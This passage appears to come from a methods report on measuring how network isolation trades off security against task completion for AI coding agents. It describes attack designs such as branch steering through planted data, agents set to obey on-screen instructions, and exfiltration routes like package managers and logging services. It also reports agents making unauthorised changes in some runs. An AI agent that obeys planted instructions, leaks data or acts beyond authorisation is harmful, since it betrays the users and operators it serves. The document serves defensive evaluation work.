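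If an agent fails a task even with open access, evaluators can't use that task to measure how much a restriction reduces task completion. They should confirm that each check accepts correct answers in several formats, and replace tasks that the agent nearly always fails with open access. They should also record every refusal of a legitimate action, since a refusal may not change the total score.

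Each run needs separate scores for harm and useful work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this to email, calendar and ticket tasks by comparing the changes an agent made with those the user had authorised. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met their goals at similar rates (87.6% and 88.1% of runs), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

Collectors should stay on after the sandbox closes because an agent's output can leak data when someone opens it, as the Copilot Cowork case showed. The evaluator should open each report in ordinary software connected to the replica and check whether a request reaches a collector.

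### Crediting the right control

When a system with several controls stops an attack, the result doesn't show which control mattered. Zingrillo and colleagues address this in STEER-Bench, a benchmark of branch steering. In branch steering, an attacker plants false data to push an agent down a harmful branch of a plan the system has already approved. The benchmark's 199 attacks fall into nine suites, each aimed at one of COBRA's protections. Every attack runs once with all of COBRA on and once with only the targeted protection off.

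No attack succeeded against the complete system. When Zingrillo and colleagues switched off the destination rules, all 24 attacks aimed at those rules succeeded, so the rules had been blocking them. When they switched off the check on where a value came from, 55% of the 33 attacks in the suite for that check succeeded. Other checks still blocked the rest, and the researchers don't attribute those blocks to the disabled check.

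This method can also understate a restriction's effect. If a file restriction and a network restriction would each stop an attack, switching off only one changes nothing, so each appears useless. The evaluator would have to switch off both to see the attack succeed. Extra checks in front of the sandbox cause the same problem in a network study, as Singh and Srinivasa's prechecks did.

Attacks that fail even with no defence need their own column in the results. Two runs aren't enough to identify them, because an attack that works 20% of the time has a 64% chance of failing both times. Selecting the attacks that worked in the main open-access runs would bias the comparison, because some worked by luck and would look weaker in any other arm, even if isolation had no effect. It is better to sort the attacks in separate pilot runs, then report results for the whole set and for the attacks that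 worked in the pilot.

An evaluator can also test the barrier without relying on attacks to fool the model. In another experiment, Zingrillo and colleagues told an agent to obey any instruction it saw on screen and ran 21 attacks that tried to send unauthorised web requests. All 21 succeeded without COBRA's web proxy and none succeeded with it. This measures containment well but not how often an ordinary agent would obey, so it is useful to test both ordinary and deliberately obedient agents.

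### How many tasks are enough

If n independent runs produce no breaches, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true breach rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For the 36 attacked runs in Singh and Srinivasa's larger set, that bound is 8.0%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, the general form of this calculation, which also covers cases where some runs do harm.

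But those 36 runs were two repeats of 18 tasks, with the model set to vary its answers as little as possible. If the second repeat adds almost no information, n should be 18, which gives an upper bound of 15.3%. The effective sample size is somewhere between 18 and 36, and 18 is the safer choice. To rule out a breach rate above 1%, an evaluator would need 299 independent attack tasks without a breach.

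Measuring utility takes even more tasks, because agents fail some of them even without isolation. Suppose isolation lowers the completion rate from 80% to 75%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each arm had its own random set of tasks, the evaluator would need about 1,090 tasks per arm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, estimates that telling 60% from 70% takes about 356.

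Running the same tasks in every arm cuts the number sharply. A task that is too hard fails in both arms and cancels out, as does one that is easy in both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula, which at these error rates is:

Tasks needed = 7.85 × V / d²

Here d is the loss to detect and V is the variance of the per-task difference between arms. With one run per arm, V is the share of tasks lost plus the share gained, minus d². Tasks can be gained because agents' results vary between runs, so an agent sometimes succeeds only in the stricter arm.

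| Design for detecting a five-point loss | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Different tasks in each arm, one run each | About 1,090 per arm |
| Same tasks, one run per arm; 10% lost and 5% gained | About 460 |
| Same tasks, one run per arm; 6% lost and 1% gained | About 210 |
| Same tasks, unlimited runs; isolation always breaks 5% of them | About 150 |

The last row is a lower limit for this example, because repeats average out the agent's luck but don't show how isolation affects tasks that aren't in the test. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark for building games, has 84 tasks and gives every model 16 attempts at each, yet a typical comparison between two models can detect only differences of 9.2 points or more. One agent's results under two policies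 should be more alike than two models' results, which would make smaller differences detectable.

If the evaluator cares only about a fixed set of tasks, running those tasks repeatedly is enough. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that about nine complete runs per agent can detect a two-point difference on a given benchmark. A company with 50 recurring jobs could use this approach, but the result would apply only to those jobs.

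Related tasks cause the same problem as repeats. *Task Success Is Not Enough* draws its 201 tasks from 47 templates, so it resamples whole templates to estimate error. When Miller accounted for related questions on one reading test, the standard error tripled. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which measures unnecessary defensive code, resamples each pair of tasks together with all their runs. The same method suits a network study, which would treat each attack task, its twin and their runs in all four arms as one unit.

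Resampling doesn't make a very small study reliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a reinforcement-learning experiment in which resampling fewer than ten runs produced false alarms about 10% of the time, instead of 5%. It also recommends stating the smallest effect that a study could have detected. Without that figure, readers may take "no significant loss" to mean "no loss".

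Four arms allow six pairwise comparisons, and testing them all raises the chance of a false positive. An evaluator can name one or two main comparisons in advance and apply a multiple-comparison correction to the others. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles such corrections, related questions and sample sizes.

### Attackers who know the policy

In a fair test, the attacker develops new attacks for each arm, knowing that arm's network policy. The attacker should also have an account on every allowlisted host where the public can open one. Replaying attacks from the open arm against an allowlist would repeat the weakness in Lan and colleagues' test, in which the attacker used only an unlisted host.

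Raftari lists routes that such tests should try, including package managers, name lookups, logging services and caches. Under full isolation, the attacker would turn to local damage or to files that leak data later.

Each attacker also needs a limit on tries per goal, such as 25, and results after 1, 5 and 25 tries are more informative than a single average. The sample size is the number of goals, not the number of runs. If an attacker fails all 25 tries on each of 20 goals, the upper bound on the share of goals it could reach within that limit is about 14%, despite the 500 runs. Attackers should practise on separate tasks so that they don't learn quirks of the test set.

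In STEER-Bench, the attacker knows how COBRA works but can't adapt to the plan COBRA made for a particular run. The attacker's 0% success rate therefore doesn't cover attackers who can try repeatedly and learn from their failures.

### Time and token cost

Davidovich and colleagues found that successful runs in Boundary-Bench took 36% more time and used 70% more tokens on tasks whose official solution the strictest policy had broken. They found no measurable change on the other tasks.

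Cost per completed task includes the money spent on failed runs, which can cost just as much as successful ones. Comparing only successful runs leaves that money out. Under the strictest policy, GPT-5.6 Luna's cost per attempted task rose by 16%, but it also completed fewer tasks, so its cost per completed task rose by about 55%, from $0.21 to $0.32. Grok 4.5's cost per completed task nearly tripled, from $0.63 to $1.85.

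Content checks can add overhead. In one sample of COBRA's runs, working out the rules for each task increased token use by 9%. If a person has to approve some requests, the evaluator should count the approval prompts and measure the waiting time. Recording when each run finished also helps, because it shows how many failures a longer time limit would have prevented.

### Reweighting to a real task mix

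A test set needs enough tasks that use the network to measure how isolation affects them, so its mix of tasks will rarely match an operator's workload. If the evaluation reports results separately for tasks that use the network and tasks that don't, the operator can estimate the overall loss in task completion by multiplying each group's loss by its share of real work and adding the results.

In Boundary-Bench, the strictest policy lowered scores by 15.8 points on tasks whose official solution it had broken and by 2.0 points on the other solvable tasks. The expected loss would be 3.4 points if tasks with broken solutions made up 10% of an operator's work, and 13 points if they made up 80%. These losses include the effects of limits on files and privileges, so a study of network isolation alone would need its own figures.

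Operators can estimate the shares by running the audit mode described earlier on ordinary work and sorting a sample of tasks by hand. Attacks also need weights, because a product that reads public web pages faces different attacks from one that reads only a company's own code, and a single breach rate can't describe both.

### A frontier instead of one score

After measuring each arm's breach rate and utility, the evaluator can plot the two measures against each other. An arm drops out if another arm is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The remaining arms form the frontier.

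In Singh and Srinivasa's larger set, only line matching (B4) and the sandbox without a network stay on the frontier. Line matching had harm in 2 of 36 attacked runs, and the sandbox without a network lost half the benign work.

Choosing between those two requires a dollar value for a completed task and for a breach. If a completed task is worth $50 and a breach costs $100,000, as in the earlier example, isolation loses an average of $25 per task. It pays for itself only if more than about 1 task in 220 contains an attack. If a tenth of the tasks needed an upload instead of half, the loss would be $5 per task and the break-even rate would be about 1 in 1,100. A single score would have imposed the same dollar values and task mix on every reader. The comparison is also rough, so a published frontier should show the uncertainty around each point.

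The evaluator should plot results for fixed and adaptive attacks separately, because an arm that is on the frontier for fixed attacks may be off it for adaptive ones. Each point should be labeled with the cost per completed task.

### A study that one team could run

The specification below would measure the trade-off for one coding agent.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Agent | One model version in one harness, with shell and file tools only |
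| Host | A fresh virtual machine for each run, with the same file permissions in every arm |
| Network | A closed replica with a package mirror, saved documentation, an approved service, an attacker's server and a logging decoy |
| Arms | Open access, allowlist, allowlist with content checks, no route |
| Benign tasks | 300, of which 120 need no network, 140 could use preloaded material and 40 need a live connection; three runs per arm |
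| Attack tasks | Twins of 150 of those tasks: 50 leaks to an unlisted server, 50 leaks through the approved service and 50 kinds of local damage; five pilot runs under open access, then three runs per arm |
| Adaptive attacks | 20 goals, with up to 25 tries per arm |
| Checks | Probes before every run, and a test of the leak detector on disguised canaries |
| Main results | Unauthorised effects, completed tasks, refused legitimate actions, time, and cost per completed task |

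The plan requires 3,600 benign runs, 2,550 attacked runs including the pilot, and at most 2,000 adaptive runs. That is at most 8,150 runs, fewer than the 9,612 scored in Boundary-Bench. At that study's costs per run, the agent's model fees would range from about $1,200 (GPT-5.6 Luna, open policy) to $11,300 (Grok 4.5, strictest policy). Writing 300 tasks that don't share templates would probably cost more than running them.

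Suppose that 60% of an operator's work needs no network, 30% could use preloaded material and 10% needs a live connection. Assume that the agent completes three quarters of its tasks under open access, that a typical task either passes nine runs in ten or fails nine in ten, and that isolation breaks every live task and a tenth of the preloadable ones. The study could then detect an overall loss of about 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3.4 points either side of the estimate. If none of the 100 outbound attack tasks led to a breach in the arm with no route, the upper bound on the breach rate there would be about 3%.

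A pilot on 30 tasks would show whether those assumptions hold. The team should then finalize the tasks, checks and main comparisons before starting the full study, and report any later correction alongside the original result.

If the budget covers only a third of the benign runs, the team should keep all 300 tasks and run each one once per arm. Under the same assumptions, this design could detect a loss as small as about 7.7 points, compared with about 8.5 points for 100 tasks with three runs per arm. It also keeps twins for all 150 attacks.
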